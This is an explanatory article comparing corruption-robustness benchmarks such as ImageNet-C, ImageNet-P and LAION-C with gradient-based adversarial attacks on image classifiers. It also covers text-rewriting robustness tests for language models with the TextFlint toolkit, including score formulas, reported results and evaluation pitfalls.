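# Testing robustness with common corruptions and rewritten text, compared with gradient-based adversarial attacks

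## What the two kinds of robustness test measure

A robustness test measures how often a machine-learning model still gives the right answer after its input changes. In one of the two main kinds, the tester applies changes that people can name and grade, such as fog on a photograph or a paraphrase of a sentence, and counts the errors. In the other, the tester uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's error, to search for the most damaging change within a small numerical limit. The tests measure what are usually called corruption robustness and adversarial robustness, respectively.

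### The parts of a test

The model under test is usually a classifier, a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. One example is an image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The tester has its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can run it on their own machine. A second example is a service that labels customer reviews "positive" or "negative". Another company runs it, and the tester can only send it text and see the label it returns.

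A test set is a collection of inputs with known correct answers that the developers kept out of training. Clean accuracy is the share of those inputs that the classifier gets right when they are unaltered. Robustness scores are mostly variations on that share, computed after altering the inputs.

Accuracy only records whether an answer is right or wrong, which is too coarse to guide a search, so the tester needs the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for 0.1. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust them and lower the loss. A gradient-based attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input and raise the loss. For a photograph,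 this gradient has one number for each colour channel of each pixel, which gives the direction in which a small change to that value raises the loss and how fast the loss rises. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so its gradient has 3,072 entries.

To compute that gradient directly, a tester needs the model's weights. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) uses "white-box" for complete knowledge of the model and "black-box" for none. A black-box tester may see predicted probabilities or only the winning label, and may have a limited number of queries. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026), a white-box auditor of a language model has access to its weights, gradients and activations (the intermediate values inside the network).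 So the tester has white-box access to the image classifier and black-box access to the review service. White-box testing is the stricter standard because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, robustness against an attacker who knows everything about the model implies robustness against one who doesn't, but not vice versa.

Both kinds of test assume that changes to the input are label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same. Cyberey and colleagues give paraphrasing and reformatting as typical label-preserving changes to text, and negation as a typical label-changing one. If the tester's program changes a customer's "I would come back" to "I would not come back", a service that switches from "positive" to "negative" is right, and a test that counts the switch as an error is faulty. Changes to photographs can also make the original label wrong, since thick enough fog hides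 the bird completely. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) state in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that they always take the correct label of an altered image to be that of the clean one. Somebody has to check this assumption for each kind and strength of change.

Adversarial tests on images usually limit the size of the change so that the true label stays the same. The change, δ, is the list of amounts that the tester adds to the pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The budget, ε, is the largest size allowed, and the norm ball is the set of all changes within it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and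 colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. These budgets come from earlier papers, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same.

Whether a change fits within the budget can depend on the norm. Adding 0.01 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image gives a change of L∞ size 0.01, less than a third of the 8/255 budget, but of L2 size 0.55, just over the L2 budget. A norm can also be a poor measure of how different an image looks. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) notes that a slight rotation looks harmless to a person but can be large in any of these norms. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend them on the grounds that the set is precisely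 defined and that a model which fails inside it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too.

### The two definitions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the ImageNet-C benchmark, set the two properties side by side. Let f be the classifier, (x, y) an input and its correct label drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and C a set of corruptions, each a function c that alters an image. Corruption robustness is

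$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

A corruption test applies one corruption at a time to the inputs, measures accuracy under each, and averages the results. The average should weight each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the real world, but those frequencies are hard to find. ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five strengths each, gives every corruption equal weight in its summary score.

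The adversarial counterpart, in the form that Hendrycks and Dietterich report as common, is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where b is a small budget (the same thing as ε) and p says which norm is in use. They describe the first quantity as average-case performance and the second as worst-case performance on small changes tailored to the classifier.

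In the second formula, the minimum stands outside the probability, so, read literally, the attacker picks one δ and adds it to every image. Most adversarial tests instead let the attacker pick a δ for each image. Suppose the test set is one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, and the attacker may use only two changes, A and B. A makes the classifier fail only on the cat, and B makes it fail only on the dog. Under the formula as written, either change leaves accuracy at 50%, so the minimum is 50%. An attacker who picks a change for each photograph can use A on the cat and B on the dog, which lowers accuracy to 0%.

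The usual quantity lets the attacker choose afresh for each input:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\big).$$

This is robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the fraction of inputs that the classifier gets right under all allowed changes. Carlini and colleagues use the loss instead of correctness, and take the maximum over changes for each input before averaging. Robust accuracy can never exceed the value of the shared-change formula, because an attacker who may vary the change between inputs can also use the same one for all of them. The 2019 formula is probably shorthand, but anyone who implements it as printed will run a weaker test and report a higher score.

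Some adversarial attacks apply the same change to every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built single changes that work on most photographs. On CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, one such change with an L2 size of 2,000 altered the predicted label of about 85% of validation images. (Pixel values here run to 255, and the average image has an L2 size of about 50,000.) Random changes of the same size altered 10%. These figures include images the network had already misclassified, so they don't convert directly into accuracy. According to *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), universal perturbations differ technically from ordinary adversarial ones only in that the same change is shared across images.

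An average is also much easier to measure than a worst case. To estimate an average, the tester draws a few hundred or a few thousand altered inputs and takes the mean. Exact robust accuracy is generally infeasible to compute. Croce and colleagues note that computing it for norm balls is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Testers instead run an attack and count an input as robust if the attack finds no damaging change. Because the attack can miss damaging changes that exist, the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Random sampling can't replace the attack because it is likely to miss rare faults. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion.

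Ford and colleagues explain why the average and worst case can differ so much in terms of the error set, which contains all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted input falls outside this set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean input lies farther than ε from the nearest point in the set. Corruption tests therefore measure how much of the neighbourhood around an input is in the error set, while adversarial tests measure how close the nearest error is.

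When images have thousands of dimensions, a classifier can be right on nearly all random changes of a given size and still have an error much closer to the original image. Suppose a linear classifier, whose boundary between two classes is flat, misclassifies an image 1% of the time under random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then −σΦ⁻¹(0.01), or about 0.23, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10-sized image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far, yet the classifier gets 99% of these copies right. Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that several of them came close to this relation between error rate in noise and distance to the nearest error.

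### Two separate choices

The two definitions from 2019 differ in which changes the test allows and in how the tester picks among them. A test can allow only changes of nameable kinds, or any change inside a norm ball. A set of changes of one nameable kind, such as motion blur or back-translation (translating a sentence into another language and back), is called a perturbation family. The tester can pick the change in advance without looking at the model, or search for one that makes the model fail. Either way of picking can be used with either set of allowed changes.

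| Allowed changes | The tester picks without looking at the model | The tester searches against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nameable kinds | Fog from a fixed program, as in ImageNet-C | The rotation, among all those up to 30°, that makes the model fail |
| Norm ball | Random noise that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255 | A gradient-based attack with the same 8/255 budget |

The bottom row isolates the effect of searching for damaging changes. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean accuracy of 94.38%. When they drew 100 random changes per image from the L∞ ball of radius 8/255, average accuracy was 91.31%. A gradient-based attack on the same model in the same ball reduced accuracy to 1.25%. The model was right for at least 99% of random changes on 79.17% of images. So for most images, few random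 changes cause an error, but a gradient-based attack can find one that does.

Researchers disagree about whether rare failures of this sort matter. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare training methods on worst-case robustness and on "probabilistic robustness", the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random change from the norm ball. They consider the probability more practical because many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. That is reasonable where nobody is trying to cause a failure, but less so against an attacker, who does not choose changes at random.

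The gap in the top row is smaller but still large. Engstrom and colleagues rotated ImageNet photographs by up to ±30°. Their standard classifier scored 75.96% on the originals and 67.90% when the angle was random. When they tried 31 evenly spaced angles for each photograph and counted it as correct only if the classifier was right at every angle, accuracy was 44.98%. When they also allowed small shifts, accuracy was 63.39% for random changes and 31.42% for the search. The search doesn't use gradients, because the tester only submits altered copies and reads the classifier's answers.

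Corruptions can sharply reduce a model's accuracy even when nobody searches for the most damaging ones. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) applied blur, brightness shifts and similar corruptions to PathMNIST, a set of tissue images from colorectal pathology. A standard network with 90.68% clean accuracy scored 40.20% under motion blur. This is far more damage than Robey and colleagues found with noise applied without a search, though the comparison is loose because the data and model differ. The paper also shows how easily the two questions are confused, since its formal definition covers random changes in a norm ball while its experiments use named corruptions such as blur.

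The rows also overlap slightly. Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C and is also close to a random draw from a norm ball. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) calls such random draws "corruptions". When a paper reports "corruption robustness", the reader has to check which changes it allowed.

The tests in the table also differ in the access they need. With the image classifier, the tester can fill all four cells. With the review service, the tester can fill the left-hand column for any change that can be written as text, and can also search for a flipped label by submitting many rewrites. A direct gradient-based attack is not possible there, because the interface returns no gradients.

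## Testing an image classifier with standard corruptions

ImageNet-C is a set of altered copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs (50 per category). The tester runs a trained classifier on the copies, counts its errors and combines the counts into one score. The test uses only the predicted labels, so black-box access is enough.

### The corruptions and the rules

Hendrycks and Dietterich picked 15 corruptions that occur often in real photographs and sorted them into four groups.

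| Group | Corruptions | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus, frosted windows, a camera that moves quickly |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, stretching of small regions, enlargement of small images, file compression |

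Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, from slight to nearly destructive. That makes 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Some corruptions also vary within a severity level. The fog program, for example, draws a new cloud for each photograph. The benchmark also has smaller versions, including CIFAR-10-C.

Developers may train the classifier on the ImageNet training set and any other data, but they should not train it on the benchmark's 15 corruptions, and if they do, they should say so. The benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it hasn't seen before, and training on a corruption may teach it to handle that one and little else. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur did not enable it to handle others. They allow training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions,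 such as uniform noise.

Developers still need some corrupted images to choose between versions of a model. ImageNet-C has four extra corruptions for this, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation (stronger or weaker colours).

### From errors to a score

For a given corruption, let $e_1$ to $e_5$ be the classifier's error rates at the five severity levels, and $a_1$ to $a_5$ those of AlexNet, an ImageNet network from 2012. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the tester divides the classifier's errors by AlexNet's. The corruption error is

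$$\mathrm{CE}=\frac{e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4+e_5}{a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4+a_5}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A classifier can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on all images, clean ones included. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds. With $e_0$ and $a_0$ as the two networks' error rates on clean images, it is

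$$\text{Relative CE}=\frac{(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4+e_5)-5e_0}{(a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4+a_5)-5a_0}.$$

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

Suppose a classifier has a clean error of 24%, and errors of 40, 50, 60, 75 and 85% at the five levels of one corruption. If these sum to 310 and AlexNet's errors sum to 390, the corruption error is 310/390, or 79.5%. For the relative score, the tester subtracts the clean error from each of the five errors. This leaves 190 for the classifier and 172.5 for AlexNet, whose clean error is 43.5%, so the relative corruption error is 190/172.5, or 110%. On average, the corruption raises the classifier's error by 38 percentage points and AlexNet's by 34.5. The classifier is still right more often than AlexNet on the corrupted images, but only because its clean error is so much lower.

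In Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative formula, the clean error is subtracted at every level. They write the formula with a summation sign and no brackets around the difference, so a reader could think the clean error is subtracted only once. For ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, under Gaussian noise, subtracting it at every level gives about 104%, the figure they report, whereas subtracting it once gives about 83%.

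Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that ResNet does better than AlexNet under corruption mostly because it is more accurate in general. Some other designs do better than ResNet-50 on both scores. DenseNet-121 makes slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), but its mCE is 73.4% and its relative mCE is 92.8%. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, has an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

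An mCE of 76.7% does not mean that the network gets 76.7% of corrupted images wrong. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, report ResNet-50's plain accuracy on ImageNet-C as 39.2%, which is an error rate of 60.8%. Many papers report this plain average instead, which is not interchangeable with mCE.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also affects how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise, so one extra percentage point of error on brightness raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. The effect is stronger in the relative score. JPEG compression lowers accuracy by only 17 points for AlexNet and about 23 for ResNet-50, but this modest gap gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 132%. Under brightness changes, its relative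 corruption error is 62%. ResNet-50 loses less accuracy than AlexNet on five of the 15 corruptions, even though its average relative corruption error is 105.0%.

Relative mCE means little without the clean error, because a classifier that gets every image wrong, clean or corrupted, loses no accuracy to corruption and gets a score of zero.

### Stability from frame to frame

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures whether a classifier's answer stays the same while the image changes a little at a time. It turns each validation photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of change. In one sequence the photograph slides sideways by a pixel per frame, and in another its scale changes gradually. The score for m sequences of n frames is the flip probability:

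$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{K}{m(n-1)},$$

where K is the number of frames, over all the sequences, whose predicted label differs from the one for the previous frame. Each sequence has n − 1 steps from one frame to the next, so the flip probability is the share of steps at which the label changes. Frames with random noise have no natural order, so for these the tester compares each frame with the clean photograph instead.

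ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, has a flip probability of 15.6% when the scale changes. This means its label changes between four and five times on average over 30 steps, though a person would see the same object throughout. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability of 23.5% gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66%. The mean flip rate is the average of these rates over the ten kinds of change.

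The ImageNet-P flip rate is calculated without the correct labels. A classifier that gives every frame the same label gets a perfect score, so ImageNet-P can only supplement a test of accuracy. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P can also rank models differently. VGG-19, an older network, has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C (88.9% against 84.7%) but a better mean flip rate on ImageNet-P (66.9% against 72.8%).

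### Released files and corruption in memory

The tester can download the released corrupted images, or run the corruption programs on the validation photographs and pass the results straight to the classifier. The two methods are not quite equivalent because the released files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so each image has some compression damage in addition to its named corruption.

Ford and colleagues found that compressing the corrupted images can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. They trained Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, on photographs with added Gaussian noise and then tested it on the highest level of Gaussian noise. It was 57% accurate when they corrupted the images in memory and 10% accurate on the released files, which are compressed. In one example, the model labelled a noisy space shuttle correctly with 99% confidence but labelled the compressed version a submarine,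 although people can hardly see the difference between the two images.

The choice also changes what a tester would conclude about training with noise, as these accuracies from the same experiments show.

| Test | Training | In memory | Released files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, average of five levels | Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Gaussian noise, average of five levels | With noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |
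| Contrast, level 3 | Ordinary | 53.9% | 42.0% |
| Contrast, level 3 | With noise | 47.6% | 42.4% |

When the corruptions are applied in memory, training with noise raises accuracy by 27 points under Gaussian noise and lowers it by 6 points under the contrast corruption. On the compressed files, the gain is less than 4 points and the loss disappears. Compression probably makes the noise too different from the noise used in training, though Ford and colleagues did not isolate the mechanism.

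Both versions are acceptable, since real photographs often arrive as JPEGs, but a paper has to state which one it used because their scores are not comparable. The original scores, including ResNet-50's 76.7%, come from the JPEG files rather than from images corrupted in memory. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its files store the pixel values without further compression.

### Training methods that resemble the test

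Many methods for improving robustness use data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images. Developers leave out the 15 test corruptions, as the rules require, but an alteration with a different name can have much the same effect as one of them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* by training CIFAR-10 classifiers on images with several shifted copies laid over one another, which looks like a blur. These classifiers did much better than an ordinary one under motion blur, while classifiers trained on colour changes did no better.

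They then measured the resemblance. For any alteration t, let φ(t) be the average change that it causes in the last hidden layer of a network that they had trained without special augmentation. The minimal sample distance between a training method and a corruption is

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|\varphi(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[\varphi(c)]\big\|,$$

where A is a sample of 100,000 alterations from the training method and the expectation averages over random versions of the corruption. The formula takes the nearest alteration because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error under impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero.

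They calculated this distance for 512 training methods, one for each combination of nine simple alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so methods closer to a corruption tended to make fewer errors on it. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

This suggests that a good score on ImageNet-C may not carry over to other corruptions. To check, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruption programs and built a new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, from the ten most unlike ImageNet-C by a related distance. They chose the ten before looking at how the augmentation methods performed, and set the severity levels so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training makes about as many errors as it does on ImageNet-C. The error rates below are plain averages, with corruptions applied in memory.

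| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over ordinary training, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of alterations) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1, then 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8, then 1.1 |
| AugMix (blended chains of simple alterations) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9, then 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1, then 9.4 |

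Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. Patch Gaussian adds noise to training images, and three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are types of noise. The new set is not simply harder, because five robust models that don't depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on it.

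ImageNet-C-bar is also a small sample, with only ten corruptions. Without two of them, AutoAugment would have scored 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. So the table is good evidence that gains on ImageNet-C overstate gains elsewhere, but weak evidence of the size of the difference.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general problem, in which optimising a system too narrowly for a specified metric harms the broader requirement or the main task. It reviews 74 papers that propose or optimise such metrics. In 62 of them the researchers tried to improve the metric, and 59 contained no recommendation about how developers should use it. Augmentation for ImageNet-C is a mild case, since the methods in the table still beat ordinary training on unfamiliar corruptions.

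Mintun and colleagues point out that the four spare corruptions are too similar to the 15 in the test to reliably reveal overfitting, since a method that overfits to the test will probably do well on them too. They recommend holding back a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final evaluation, just as developers hold back test images.

A classifier can also adapt to the corruptions during the test. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale intermediate values using averages and variances from the training data. Benz and colleagues recalculated these statistics from 32 unlabelled images with the same corruption and severity as the test images, without changing the learned weights. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%, and its mCE fell from 76.7% to 64.9%.

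Benz and colleagues argue that this is realistic for a self-driving car, because the weather usually stays the same long enough to collect a few images. It is much less realistic for a service that receives unrelated photographs from many users. In both cases, the score measures something different from a fixed model's score, so it should not appear in the same ranking without a label.

### Training data that already contains the corruptions

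When Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, they could assume that a typical classifier had learned from ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Many later models learned from huge collections of web images, such as the LAION datasets. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that these models' training images already include blur, noise and compression damage, so a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect training on similar corruptions.

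They give three kinds of evidence. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images. Second, they compared the collections using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the features of two image sets differ. The distance from LAION is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new benchmark. Third, models perform much better on ImageNet-C than on the new benchmark.

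The last point is the weakest. Li and colleagues picked distortions that current models struggled with, and tuned the highest severity level until either people or a standard vision model did no better than guessing. Low accuracy was therefore partly a result of how they designed the test. The search and the distance measure show that ImageNet-C is closer to web data, but not how much of any model's score comes from that similarity. A direct test would compare models trained on web images with and without the corrupted ones.

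How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. If a camera has to work in fog, training the model on foggy images helps, and accuracy on foggy photographs is still the right measure. But if the tester wants to predict how well the model will handle unforeseen changes, prior exposure to the test corruptions inflates the score.

The new benchmark, LAION-C, uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web:

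- **Mosaic:** small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image.
- **Glitched:** segments of the image and its colour channels shift sideways.
- **Vertical lines:** short bent line segments replace the image's detail.
- **Geometric shapes:** squares, circles and stars cover the image.
- **Stickers:** patches from other photographs cover the image.
- **Luminance checkerboard:** the squares of a grid become alternately lighter and darker.

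Each distortion has five levels. The task is simpler than in ImageNet-C, with 16 broad categories such as "dog" and "boat" instead of 1,000, so that people can take the same test. Applying every distortion at every level to 273 photographs per category produces 131,040 images.

To check that the distorted images still contain enough information, Li and colleagues trained a large vision model on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so most of the images can still be classified. Because training on a test's distortions can raise scores this much, Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C.

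The results for some of the models, and for the 19 people who took the test, were as follows.

| Model or observer | Clean ImageNet accuracy | LAION-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8% | 67.5% |
| EVA02-L | 90.1% | 66.8% |
| ViT-L, pre-trained by OpenAI | 88.3% | 57.8% |
| Best person on each distortion | | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | | 50.2% |
| Average person | | 47.0% |
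| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 81.2% | 19.9% |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how the best models of 2025 and 2026 would rank. It does show that two models can differ much more on corrupted images than on clean ones. ResNet-50 is less than 9 points behind EVA-G on clean photographs but almost 48 points behind on LAION-C.

ImageNet-C separates strong models less well. Li and colleagues found 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on it, more than 20 points above the 39.2% that Benz and colleagues reported for ResNet-50. The two benchmarks still rank these 40 models fairly similarly. Their rank correlation (Kendall's tau) is 0.66, which means they put roughly five out of six pairs in the same order. ImageNet-C is therefore still useful for a rough ranking, and the contamination argument is much weaker for models trained only on ImageNet.

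The comparison with people needs care because participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to answer. The best participants still beat every model in the full results on mosaics (58.0% against 53.6%) and were about level on glitched images. The models' overall lead comes mainly from the luminance checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. At the highest level, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models identify it from the visible background. A model that correctly labels a covered boat from the surrounding water might fail on a boat in a car park.

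## Testing a language system with rewritten text

Testers can measure a language model's robustness in the same way as an image classifier's. They use fixed programs to rewrite a set of texts with known answers, then compare the model's scores on the original and rewritten versions. Keeping the answers correct is harder than with photographs, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

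*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a toolkit that automates the procedure for 12 language tasks in English and Chinese. The toolkit applies transformations, which are rules or programs that rewrite a text without using information about the model under test. It has 20 universal transformations, which suit most tasks, and 60 task-specific ones.

### From settings file to report

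A test with the toolkit has five steps.

1. The tester writes a short settings file that names the task and the transformations. In one example for a sentiment classifier, the file asks for simulated scanning errors with a probability setting of 0.3, and for a chain that inserts adverbs and then swaps named entities.
2. The program rewrites every text that a transformation fits, and saves each new text with its original.
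3. It computes several quality measures for the new texts and discards those that fall short.
4. The model answers the original and the rewritten texts.
5. The program charts the change in score for each transformation and groups the results by the part of language concerned, such as word forms or syntax.

The transformations range from single letters to whole sentences.

| Transformation | What it does | Example |
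|---|---|---|
| Typos | Inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces a letter | "Ireland" becomes "Irland" |
| Keyboard | Imitates a slip of the finger | "word" becomes "worf" |
| Ocr | Imitates the mistakes of software that reads text from pictures | "like" becomes "l1ke" |
| SwapSyn | Replaces a word with a synonym | "loves" becomes "likes" |
| BackTrans | Translates the text into another language and back | A paraphrase of the whole sentence |
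| TwitterType | Adds irrelevant text in the style of a social media post | A user name in front, a link at the end |
| SwapLonger (task-specific) | Writes out an abbreviation | "USTC" becomes "University of Science and Technology of China" |

Back-translation is the toolkit's main way to paraphrase a whole sentence. Gui and colleagues use it to test whether a model has learned the meaning of a text or only its wording. A later section covers how to grade the strength of such a rewrite.

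Many transformations apply to only some of the texts, so each comparison has its own set of originals. In the restaurant reviews discussed below, one transformation applies to 847 texts and another to 582. The tester should compare the score on the rewritten texts with the score on their originals, not with accuracy on the full test set.

Testers can download 6,903 ready-made datasets, which Gui and colleagues produced from 24 existing ones. The toolkit can also select part of a test set, such as the longest fifth of the texts, and it includes attack recipes that do use the model being tested.

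### Tests of stability and tests of meaning

Whether a transformation is label-preserving depends on the task. Suppose a program changes "John lives in Ireland" to "John doesn't live in Ireland". A system that finds names should still mark John as a person and Ireland as a place, but a system that decides whether John lives in Ireland should change its answer.

Some transformations are designed to change the correct answer. Gui and colleagues give an example from aspect-based sentiment analysis, in which the model must identify the writer's opinion of one named target. The review is "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", and the target is the burgers. RevTgt, short for "reverse target", changes the review to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries", so the correct answer changes from positive to negative. RevNon reverses the opinion of something other than the target, producing "Tasty burgers, but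 soggy fries", and the correct answer stays positive.

RevNon tests stability, and RevTgt tests whether the model follows meaning. A model that ignored every edit would keep its full score under RevNon, but under RevTgt it would fail every text it had previously got right. Running only label-preserving transformations would therefore not reveal its flaw. A model that answered "negative" whenever a text contained an unfavourable word would do badly under RevNon and well under RevTgt.

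The accuracies below were measured on the restaurant reviews in SemEval 2014, a standard dataset. LSTM is an older type of network, and BERT was a widely used language model at the time.

| Model | RevTgt, before and after | RevNon, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.42%, 19.30% | 85.91%, 73.42% |
| BERT-base | 90.44%, 37.17% | 90.55%, 52.46% |
| BERT+aspect | 90.32%, 62.59% | 91.41%, 57.04% |
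| Average of ten models | 86.83%, 31.16% | 87.78%, 67.73% |

The LSTM seems to give the same answer after a rewrite more often than BERT-base does, which helps it under RevNon and hurts it under RevTgt. But the rest of the text still affects its answers, since its accuracy falls to 44.63% under AddDiff, which adds opinions about other aspects of the restaurant.

The set-up may explain part of BERT-base's large fall to 37.17%. BERT+aspect, as its name suggests, receives the target as part of its input. If BERT-base doesn't, its input doesn't specify whether the question is about the burgers or the fries, and it will make more mistakes once the two opinions differ.

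The size of the drop also varies widely between transformations in named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and sorting them into categories such as person or place. The score here is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's names that are correct) and recall R (the share of the true names that it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Gui and colleagues tested ten models on CoNLL 2003, another standard dataset.

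| Transformation | Average F1, before and after | Range of the ten models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ConcatSent: join several texts into one | 91.07, 89.45 | 86.88 to 90.73 |
| EntTypos: misspell the names | 91.81, 82.69 | 74.32 to 86.78 |
| SwapLonger: write out abbreviated names | 91.06, 65.10 | 51.10 to 79.28 |
| OOV: use names outside the model's vocabulary | 91.06, 64.32 | 43.55 to 73.45 |
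| CrossCategory: use names from another category | 91.06, 44.28 | 41.33 to 47.19 |

Joining texts together hardly lowers the scores, while replacing the names lowers them greatly. Gui and colleagues conclude that general changes may miss the main weaknesses of models on a task, and that testers need transformations written for that task. This is plausible, but the CrossCategory score is only fair if the answer key fits the new name. If the program replaces an organisation with "Shanghai" and the key still lists an organisation, a model that correctly answers "place" is marked wrong.

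All ten models also score within six points of each other under CrossCategory, although they differ by up to 30 points under OOV. They may share a weakness, or a fixed part of the answer key may be wrong. A tester could find out which by reading a few dozen of the altered sentences.

Added text can be harmless or very damaging, depending on what it contains. AddSentDiverse adds distracting sentences to a passage in which a reading comprehension model has to find the answer to a question. This lowered the average share of exactly correct answers from 74.63% to 28.25%. Moving the sentence that holds the answer elsewhere in the passage lowered it by less than one percentage point.

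Combining two transformations doesn't always lower scores by the sum of their separate effects. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, synonym swaps lowered scores by an average of 6.49 points, and NumWord, which requires reasoning about numbers, lowered them by 35.41. The combination lowered them by 37.73, so most of the drop came from NumWord.

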